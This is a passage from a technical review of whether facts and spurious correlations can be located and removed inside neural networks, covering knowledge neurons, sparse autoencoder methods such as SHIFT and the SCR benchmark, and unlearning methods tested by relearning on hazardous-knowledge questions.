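Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for more than one wording, divided by the number found for any wording. If 50 neurons are found for a fact in total, and 10 of them are found for more than one wording, the score is 0.2. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts scored below a low cutoff under all three localization methods they tried. These facts had an average score of about 0.03, and the facts above the cutoff averaged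 less than 0.2.

Some of this inconsistency could come from errors in the localization methods, so Chen and colleagues also tried to erase the facts by setting the weights of the chosen neurons to zero. The table gives their results for the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b. Higher scores are better in the first three columns. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large rise means the erasure damaged the model in general.

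| Neurons erased | Erasure, same wording | Erasure, other wordings | Unrelated questions preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Chosen for consistency | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings affected them all, but it also doubled the perplexity and damaged answers to unrelated questions. Taken alone, these two results support the argument that an association is spread out and tied to useful abilities.

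The last row weakens that argument. To select the neurons in that row, Chen and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over the wordings and subtracted a penalty if the score varied a lot. This selection kept three quarters of the effect on other wordings while causing less than a tenth of the rise in perplexity. Most of the damage therefore came from neurons that contributed little to the erasure. But none of the three selections erased the facts reliably, even for the original wording.

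Chen and colleagues also found that attention heads help select which neurons respond. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a question, the activations of its knowledge neurons fell, while those of other neurons hardly changed. An engineer who searches only the MLPs may therefore find the neurons for one context and miss those that attention would activate in another.

### Whether single neurons have readable meanings

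A neuron can contribute to a fact without having a meaning people can recognize. For several years, most researchers assumed that neurons in language models had no such meaning, and they commonly attributed this to superposition. Then Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. By late 2026, researchers openly disagreed about whether neurons have recognizable meanings.

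In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable after all. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of networks. Neurons in many recent language models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

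The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He explains such cases by growth during training. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, things share a neuron because they are related, and not just because they rarely occur together. In small image networks, Cammarata found single neurons that covered many kinds of car, and cutting out such a neuron to remove one kind would affect the others.

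*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, measured how many neurons a model needs at any one moment. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. From a description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which made the task easier. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

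A reply on the forum LessWrong, by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models. It asked how many neurons each model must keep for every token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed went up:

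| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. When that expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Nobody had yet checked whether this was also true of Goodfire's model.

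These results don't contradict Cammarata's estimate, since a model could need 286,000 neurons for one token even if each had a single clear function. They also don't show how many neurons a fact needs, because the neurons that matter change from token to token, and a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide serious damage to a few rare facts. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), calls for tests on unusual inputs, such as gibberish and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Spurious correlations also tend to cause errors on unusual inputs.

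### From reading a fact to removing it

The most direct evidence on where language models store facts comes from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Earlier studies mostly described a neuron by the inputs that activate it, but Shone and Dunlap also examined what it adds to the model's output. An active neuron always adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to the hidden state. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they therefore treat it as a push in a fixed direction whose strength depends on context, which lets them examine which words that push makes more likely.

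In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, pushing the model toward the word "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

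Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, rather than to a single "Eiffel Tower neuron". Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so they call facts distributed but still readable. A Chinese news report on the work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives a range of 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. It puts the size of a tested model at about 460,000 neurons, so even 273 would be only about 0.06% of them.

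Knowing what each neuron represents isn't enough to determine whether a fact can be removed. Suppose that 100 neurons each add 0.1 to a model's score for "García Márquez" as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and that this answer leads the runner-up, "Borges", by 4 points. Switching off any one of these neurons reduces the lead to 3.9 and leaves the answer unchanged, however clear that neuron's meaning is. An engineer would have to switch off 41 of them to change the answer.

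The side effects depend on what else those 41 neurons do. A fact that leads by the same 4 points but uses only five of them would lose half a point, so the model would still recall it. The model's knowledge of who wrote *Love in the Time of Cholera*, also by García Márquez, might use nearly all of them and be lost too. A description of each neuron can suggest which facts are at risk, but measuring the overlap requires a test. The "John" neuron has one clear output, but switching it off to suppress knowledge of a hacking tool would also weaken an answer about the Bible.

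According to 新智元, when the researchers intervened on the neurons that recalled the novel's author, García Márquez, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The neurons for "Latin American" and "writer" presumably still worked, and Borges fits both. With one association suppressed, the answer therefore depended on the remaining ones, much as deleting one spurious feature in Khani and Liang's regression example increased the weight on another.

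An edit can be clean even if individual neurons aren't readable. In the two-neuron example of ROME, each neuron helped store the memories of both landmarks, but the edit changed only one memory.

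## Switching off spurious features found by sparse autoencoders

Engineers have to find a spurious direction before they can project it out. Erasers such as LEACE calculate it from examples labeled with the spurious attribute. A sparse autoencoder works without labels, splitting a model's activations into thousands of features that a person can inspect one at a time and switch off if they look spurious.

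### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to copy the activations h of another model, which stays fixed. Its encoder turns h into a long list of feature activations f₁ to f_m, none of them negative. Its decoder then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

Each direction dᵢ usually has length 1, and together they form the dictionary. Training lowers this loss:

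L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction, and the sum multiplied by λ penalizes feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any given input. Some designs replace the activity penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once.

The two-neuron bird classifier shows why this might separate features that share neurons. A picture with only the background feature, at strength 1, has activations h = s = (0.71, −0.71). Describing these activations neuron by neuron takes two numbers whose absolute values sum to 1.41. A dictionary feature that points along s describes them with one number, 1, so the penalty is smaller.

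The same penalty can merge features. If bird and background are both present, h = c + s = (1.41, 0). The penalty would be 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate features, but 1.41 for one merged feature. An SAE trained on data where the two nearly always occur together would therefore tend to learn the merged feature, and switching it off would remove the bird along with the background. Researchers usually train SAEs on broad collections of text, where a correlation peculiar to one classifier's training data should be weaker.

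### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

The method SHIFT comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They already had SAEs for every layer, with 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. SHIFT then works as follows:

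1. Estimate from gradients how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Have a person judge each one, from the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of them, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
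3. Set those features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the gender column below, "professor" counts as a guess of "male" and "nurse" as a guess of "female", so 50% means the answers don't depend on gender.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
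|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Most impressively, the classifier didn't go back to using gender during the further training, even though gender still predicted the label perfectly in that data. By contrast, when Deng and colleagues trained a new last layer on biased data, most of the old bias returned. The 55 features therefore seem to have held most of the gender information that the classifier could easily use. That information was spread over dozens of features but was largely separable from information about profession.

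The comparison with neurons is less conclusive. Marks and colleagues chose the 55 neurons using gender labels from the balanced data, an advantage SHIFT didn't have, and switching them off still helped much less. But 55 neurons may be too few. In a separate test on grammar, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Marks and colleagues also found almost none of the neurons interpretable, though other researchers have since disputed this for larger models.

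### The Spurious Correlation Removal score

One small model and one pair of professions don't show how well the method works in general. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, turned SHIFT into an automatic measurement, the Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) score:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

Each A is accuracy on balanced test data. Suppose the biased classifier gets 60% right and a classifier trained on balanced data gets 90%. If switching off some features raises the biased classifier to 75%, the score is 15/30 = 0.5, because the edit closed half the gap. A score of 1 means the edit closed the whole gap, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy. By this formula, SHIFT scored 0.86 before the further training.

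The automatic version replaces the human judge with a probe trained to predict the spurious attribute, and switches off the features that contribute most to that probe. It uses several pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious attribute, and pairs of Amazon product categories, with reviewer sentiment as the spurious attribute.

Scores are much lower than SHIFT's. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on each of several public SAEs. These are the averages for two dictionaries trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and one trained on Llama-3.1-8B:

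| Features switched off | Gemma, 16,000 features | Gemma, 65,000 features | Llama, 32,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The best result closes about two fifths of the gap. In the smaller Gemma dictionary, the score falls when more than 50 features are switched off, presumably because the additional features also carry information about the profession or product. In the larger dictionary, more features must be switched off to reach a similar score.

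Karvonen and colleagues saw the same decline in most designs as they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Switching off a fixed number of features removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but this didn't fully explain the decline, since several designs still did worse even when more features were switched off. The main exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries to keep broad features alongside narrow ones. It had the best SCR scores on Gemma-2-2B and generally improved with size, though its advantage disappeared on the smaller Pythia-160M.

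*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained end to end, to preserve the model's output, had notably lower spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores than ordinary SAEs, even though they preserved the model's predictions about equally well.

Another possible weakness is that each SAE feature has two directions, one that the encoder uses to detect it and one that the decoder uses to write it back. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that the decoder's direction can match a real feature exactly while the encoder fails to activate when that feature is present, in which case switching off the SAE feature does nothing.

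Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, proposed forcing the inner product of the two directions to equal 1 for every feature. With 65,000 features, this raised SCR scores on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was slightly better when about 110 or fewer features were active at once. Above that, aligned training was better by a growing margin. They suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be selective, but the Gemma result is evidence against this, because an SAE with more active features is less selective.

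### Whether the score measures what it should

Chanin advises researchers not to use SCR at all. He tested it on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could build a perfect dictionary for the 4,096 most common ones. With ten features switched off, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary. With 50 or more switched off, SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score worse. On Gemma-2-2B, the score with 500 features switched off fell as the SAEs trained.

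The SCR score can distinguish a real SAE from a random one. It fell from 0.21 to about zero when Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions in a real SAE or replaced the SAE with a random one. But a small difference in score is weak evidence that one design is better than another. With ten features switched off, the scores of two single runs on the larger Gemma dictionary would have to differ by about 0.03 to be reliably different. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, likewise consider benchmarks on real language models too noisy to tell improved designs apart. Researchers were still using SCR in November 2026, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026).

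The artificial data matter most for the question of whether correlations can be cut out. The core and spurious features in that data had separate directions by construction, yet even a perfect dictionary didn't get the top score. A low SCR score on a real model is therefore weak evidence that the model has entangled the two features. The score may be low because of the dictionary or the way the test chooses which features to switch off.

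### Splitting, absorption and missing features

One known fault of dictionaries is that a broad feature can split into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. An engineer who wants to remove gender then has to find every narrow feature related to it.

SAE features can also suffer from absorption, which can happen whenever one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE that activates both a "pig" and a "mammal" feature for a pig incurs the sparsity penalty for both. It can reduce the penalty by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pigs" instead, with the pig feature's direction representing both "pig" and "mammal". Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that might fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

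Absorption makes spurious correlations harder to remove by switching off features. Suppose a dictionary has features for "female" and "actress", and the "actress" feature has absorbed the information that the person is a woman. Switching off "female" then leaves the gender of actresses in place, and switching off "actress" removes their profession along with their gender. The dictionary would entangle the two even if the model stored them along perfectly separate directions.

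Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail to learn some features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. An SAE might therefore miss a spurious feature that is rare in its training data, such as one hospital's X-ray marker, and so offer no way to switch it off.

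Features can also behave differently on new kinds of data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, mention a refusal feature that researchers identified in chat data and that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. An edit meant to remove a spurious correlation between gender and profession should fix cases where the correlation no longer holds, but Lee, Liu and colleagues warn that it may fail in those cases if it relies on features from an SAE trained on text in which the two are strongly correlated.

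Even when a sparse autoencoder finds the right kind of feature, switching off that one feature may not be enough. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching off a selected feature throughout an image lowered the classifier's score for the correct class by only 0.098 on average. Switching off random features had almost no effect, so the selected ones did matter, but the classifier's evidence was spread over many features and parts of the image.

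### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never copies the activations perfectly. If ε is the error, then h = ĥ + ε. Experimenters who switch off feature i usually add the error back, so that nothing else changes. The model then continues with

(ĥ − fᵢdᵢ) + ε = h − fᵢdᵢ

The edit subtracts only one feature's contribution, so any information about gender in the autoencoder's error, ε, remains. In Marks and colleagues' work, the error made up 1% to 15% of the variance. Even an error this small could reveal a person's gender, because a single direction among hundreds can be enough. Removing the error too isn't a good solution, because removing it from the hidden states severely disrupted the model in their grammar tests.

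The sparsity penalty itself puts some of the spurious feature into the error. Suppose that a feature is present with strength a, and that the SAE has exactly the right direction for it. The encoder then does best by choosing the f that minimizes

(a − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = a − λ/2. If a is 1 and λ is 0.2, the SAE gives 0.9, and switching the feature off leaves 0.1 of it behind. Brzozowski and Chung describe this problem, called feature shrinkage, and combine their method with a different penalty that reduces it. Linear concept erasure avoids this leftover because it works on all of h, including anything a dictionary would miss.

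### Simple baselines and the case for the method

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on ordinary activations. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, they picked the method that did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test result. SAE probes also didn't help when data were scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were noisy. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, logistic regression generalized better overall.

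They then checked whether spurious features were the cause. For three of those eight tasks, they built a probe from eight SAE features and had a language model rank the features by how relevant their descriptions were. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the lowest-ranked feature responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the top feature raised the probe's score on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the third, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician, they concluded that all eight features were necessary. So removing features based on their descriptions can help on unfamiliar data, but not reliably.

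Korznikov and colleagues question whether the usual tests show that SAEs learn anything meaningful. They trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. These scored nearly as well as normal SAEs for readability (0.87 versus 0.90) and about the same for editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72).

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tests, but they found that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons. They also found that SAEs trained on a fully trained language model did much better on SCR than SAEs trained on a randomly initialized one, though they caution that scores from such different models are hard to compare. Finally, they argue that setting features to zero is a demanding test, because it removes a concept's influence only if the engineer has found every feature that carries it, whereas steering just a few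 features can change a model's behavior.

Others think the faults can be fixed. Matryoshka SAEs and aligned training each address specific faults. One existing design recovered 99.9% of the features in the simpler of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests, where all features were equally common.

The best argument for SHIFT is that it doesn't need labels for the spurious attribute, or even advance knowledge of what the attribute is. Marks and colleagues designed it for cases where no examples break the correlation, so there is no balanced data for retraining the last layer. SCR lacks this advantage because it chooses features with a probe trained on the spurious attribute. With those labels, an engineer could use LEACE instead.

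The advantage therefore depends on whether SAEs help people notice correlations they didn't know about. Kantamneni and colleagues initially found SAEs promising for this, but then got similar results with simple methods without SAEs. They add that SAEs might still be useful for other tasks.

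## Deleting knowledge from weights and testing whether it is gone

Switching off a sparse autoencoder's features changes what a model computes while it runs, but not its weights. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Developers would like to use it to remove private records, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, because filtering the training data and retraining a large model from scratch is rarely practical.

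Researchers have tested unlearning more thoroughly than any other attempt to delete one thing from a model's weights. It usually targets knowledge, such as the year of an event, rather than a correlation. A model needs a fact only when a prompt involves it, but may use a spurious correlation on almost every input. Still, gradient descent stores both by adjusting all the weights together. A reliable way to delete facts would therefore weaken the argument that learned associations can't be cut out, while repeated failure would support that argument, provided the failure comes from how networks store facts rather than from the methods.

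### What unlearning trains a model to do

An unlearning method usually starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse and raises the loss on the forget set. Adding ordinary training on the retain set gives a method called gradient difference:

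L = −L_forget + α·L_retain

The number α sets how much the retain set counts, and α = 0 is plain gradient ascent. The first term causes trouble because it has no minimum. L_forget is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the forget text, so −L_forget keeps falling as P approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has stopped producing the text.

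Negative preference optimization (NPO), a method from 2024, fixes this by weakening the push as the text becomes less likely. If r is the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, the loss with a retain term is

L = (2/β)·log(1 + r^β) + α·L_retain

NPO's gradient has the same direction as gradient ascent's, but is multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the text has a tenth of its original probability, and 0.02 when it has a hundredth.

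Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations h of a layer inside the model instead of on its output:

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here u is a random unit vector chosen once before training, c sets how far to push along it, and h₀ is the original model's activations. The first term pushes the activations for forget texts toward a meaningless vector, and the second keeps the activations for retain texts where they were.

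### Damage to neighboring facts

A retain set can only protect what it covers, and deleting one fact can disturb many others. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight update that makes a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They then measured its cosine similarity to the updates for other statements, where 100% means the same direction:

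| Statement | Similarity to the "Paris" update |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The capital of Ukraine is Kyiv | 64% |
| The largest planet is Jupiter | 32% |
| Marie Curie discovered radium | 6% |
| The capital of France is Madrid | −5% |

A model can become less likely to output "Paris" in many ways. It could lose the link between France and Paris, but it could also lose the meaning of "capital" or the tendency to follow "is" with an answer. The gradient update changes all of these at once.

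The arithmetic is the same as for the interference that Hinton and colleagues described. For one token, the update to a weight matrix is

ΔW = −η·g·aᵀ

where a is the list of activations entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. For another fact, with activations a′, the output then changes by −η·g·(aᵀa′). Suppose that a is (2, 1, 0) for France and (2, 0, 1) for Spain. The inner product of France's activations with themselves is 5, and with Spain's it is 4, so 80% of the edit spills over to Spain.

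Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, removes the shared part before computing the update. It finds the average activation and the 24 directions along which activations vary most across the forget set, and projects them out of *a*. It does the same to *g* with 36 directions. The method assumes that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to any one fact.

In the example, the first coordinate is the shared part. Without it, France's activations become (0, 1, 0), and their inner product with Spain's is zero. Their inner product with France's own full activations falls from 5 to 1, so the update has to be scaled up fivefold to have the same effect on France, but it no longer affects Spain.

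Before settling on projection, they tried blocking the harmful parts of the update, using a third fact, about Rome, to guess which parts those were. In one slice of one weight matrix, the side effect on Madrid was 58% as large as the effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. Blocking individual weights reduced this to 33%, and blocking whole rows and columns reduced it to 5%. The facts were easier to separate by blocking the activations and gradients they share than by blocking individual weights, as one would expect if the facts are distributed but only partly entangled.

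Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and stopped the deletion when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, gradient difference and another popular method lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so they raised the limit to 3% for those two. They then trained each model on part of the deleted material to see whether the rest came back.

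After this retraining, accuracy had fallen 80 times as much with CIR as with the best competitor on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mostly because the competitors achieved so little. Falling from a perfect score to guessing among four options would be a drop of 75 points, so a ratio of 80 means that the best competitor lowered biology accuracy by less than one point. The test sets were also small, with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. When CIR was used without any training on a retain set, accuracy after retraining was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

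More generally, deleted knowledge was more likely to return when the deletion had side effects. Forgetting achieved before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% usually survived retraining, while later forgetting usually did not. Sondej and Yang think that damaging general concepts makes the model fail on the deleted facts without removing them. Further training on any biology text would then repair the concepts and bring the facts back. If they are right, an edit that leaves other abilities intact is also more likely to last.

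Sparse autoencoders offer another way to choose what to delete. MATS, a research training program, lists a study in which switching off several features at once made a model lose knowledge of several topics, but with side effects at least as large as RMU's. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) removes a concept's features directly from the weights and reports better results than earlier methods. Its success depended on whether the autoencoder had learned coherent features for the concept, and SHIFT has the same limitation.

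### Separating memorized text from reasoning

CIR requires a list of things to forget. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a general property that distinguishes memorized material. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

A memorized passage depends on exact weights, so the loss on that passage curves sharply in some direction, but the direction differs from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized passage and 0 for the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1. Averaged over many examples, the loss is therefore flatter in the directions used for memorization than in those used for general skills.

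The method works as follows:

1. Run ordinary text through the model. For a weight matrix W, record the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output.
2. Compute the averages A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ], and find their eigenvectors, the perpendicular axes along which each varies. Let μⱼ and λᵢ be the eigenvalues of A and G, which measure how strong each axis is.
3. Split W into components, one for each pair of an axis of G and an axis of A. The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ.
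4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

Merullo and colleagues used a curvature-based method to edit three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public. The model reproduced 99.9% of a set of memorized passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% after it. For memorized historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method used a list of passages to learn which weights to delete. It did nearly as well on passages like those on its list (6.0%), but the model still reproduced 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature method needed no such list, although the researchers did use memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

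The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 20%, and the damage was uneven:

| Ability | Accuracy kept, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit barely affected logical reasoning, which is strong evidence against the idea that everything in a network is entangled with everything else. Among the useful abilities, arithmetic declined most. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, but accuracy on the rarest kind, the chief executives of companies, fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and recall of facts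 depend on narrow, specialized directions like those that hold memorized text.

The same kind of cut did no visible harm in an image classifier. The classifier, a vision transformer, was trained on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the pictures, and it could learn those labels only by memorizing them. After the cut, it gave the random label for 3.5% of those pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

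A spurious correlation is probably at the other end of this scale. The background in Waterbirds predicts the correct label for 95% of the training images, so many examples depend on the weights that use it, and those weights should have high average curvature. Deleting the flat directions would tend to keep the correlation and remove memorized exceptions, such as individual landbirds on water.

### Networks whose stored concepts can be read

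In a large model, nobody can look up a fact in the weights to check whether unlearning removed it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore used two-layer networks small enough for this to be possible. The inputs are yes-or-no variables, and the network has to say whether at least one of several clauses is true. A clause is true when all its variables are, for example

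x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀

Each clause stands in for one concept. After training, some neurons have clearly positive weights on the variables of a particular clause, so the researchers can read the stored clauses from the weights. Other neurons suppress false alarms.

They deleted one clause either by gradient ascent or by subtracting a task vector, which is the change in weights from training a copy of the network to detect the clause better. They chose the settings so that the network no longer detected the deleted clause but still detected the others as well as possible. Then they trained the edited networks further on the other clauses only. For comparison, they also used distillation, which trains a fresh network to copy the old one on everything but the target clause. Distance here is one minus the cosine similarity of the clause's weights before and after, so 0 means the same direction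 and 1 means unrelated.

| Method | Distance between old and new weights | Networks that regained the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% |

Gradient ascent and task vectors removed the clause from the network's behavior but left it almost unchanged in the weights. To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on each of four variables and a bias of −3.5. When all four are true, the sum is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 and the neuron is active. Lowering each weight to 0.85 makes the sum 3.4 − 3.5 = −0.1, so the neuron is never active. The weight vector still points in the same direction, and raising the weights by 3% would bring the clause back.

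Kodama and colleagues found that training on the other clauses moved the deleted clause's weights back along the path that the erasure had taken. Between 91% and 100% of the movement was parallel to that path. A small random change might also be enough to restore the clause, but a random move in the four dimensions of a four-variable clause would average only about 42%. The weights for the other clauses moved back too, and nearly as far. Deleting one clause had evidently shifted the weights for all of them, and training to improve the others reversed the shift.

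These networks are tiny, and the distance measure ignores the size of the weights, so it would miss a clause whose weights had shrunk almost to zero. Distillation's distance of about 1 is also weak evidence of removal, because a fresh network can store the same clause in different neurons. The fact that no distilled network regained the clause is better evidence.

### The relearning test

For full-sized language models, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that doesn't require reading the weights. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the weights and U for the unlearning process, the information is gone only if

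I(U(θ), Y) = 0

I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. If the organization had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from random variation in training.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so the relearning test estimates it:

1. Collect facts that are independent of each other, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
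2. Delete all of them from the model.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the model now answers the held-out questions, the retraining can't have taught it the answers. They must still have been in the weights, and the retraining undid whatever kept the model from using them. Deeb and Roger express the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

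They tried to remove three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training: the years of historical events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. They used gradient difference, RMU, and training on random wrong answers, and considered only unlearning that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. Recovery rates were at least 88% in every case.

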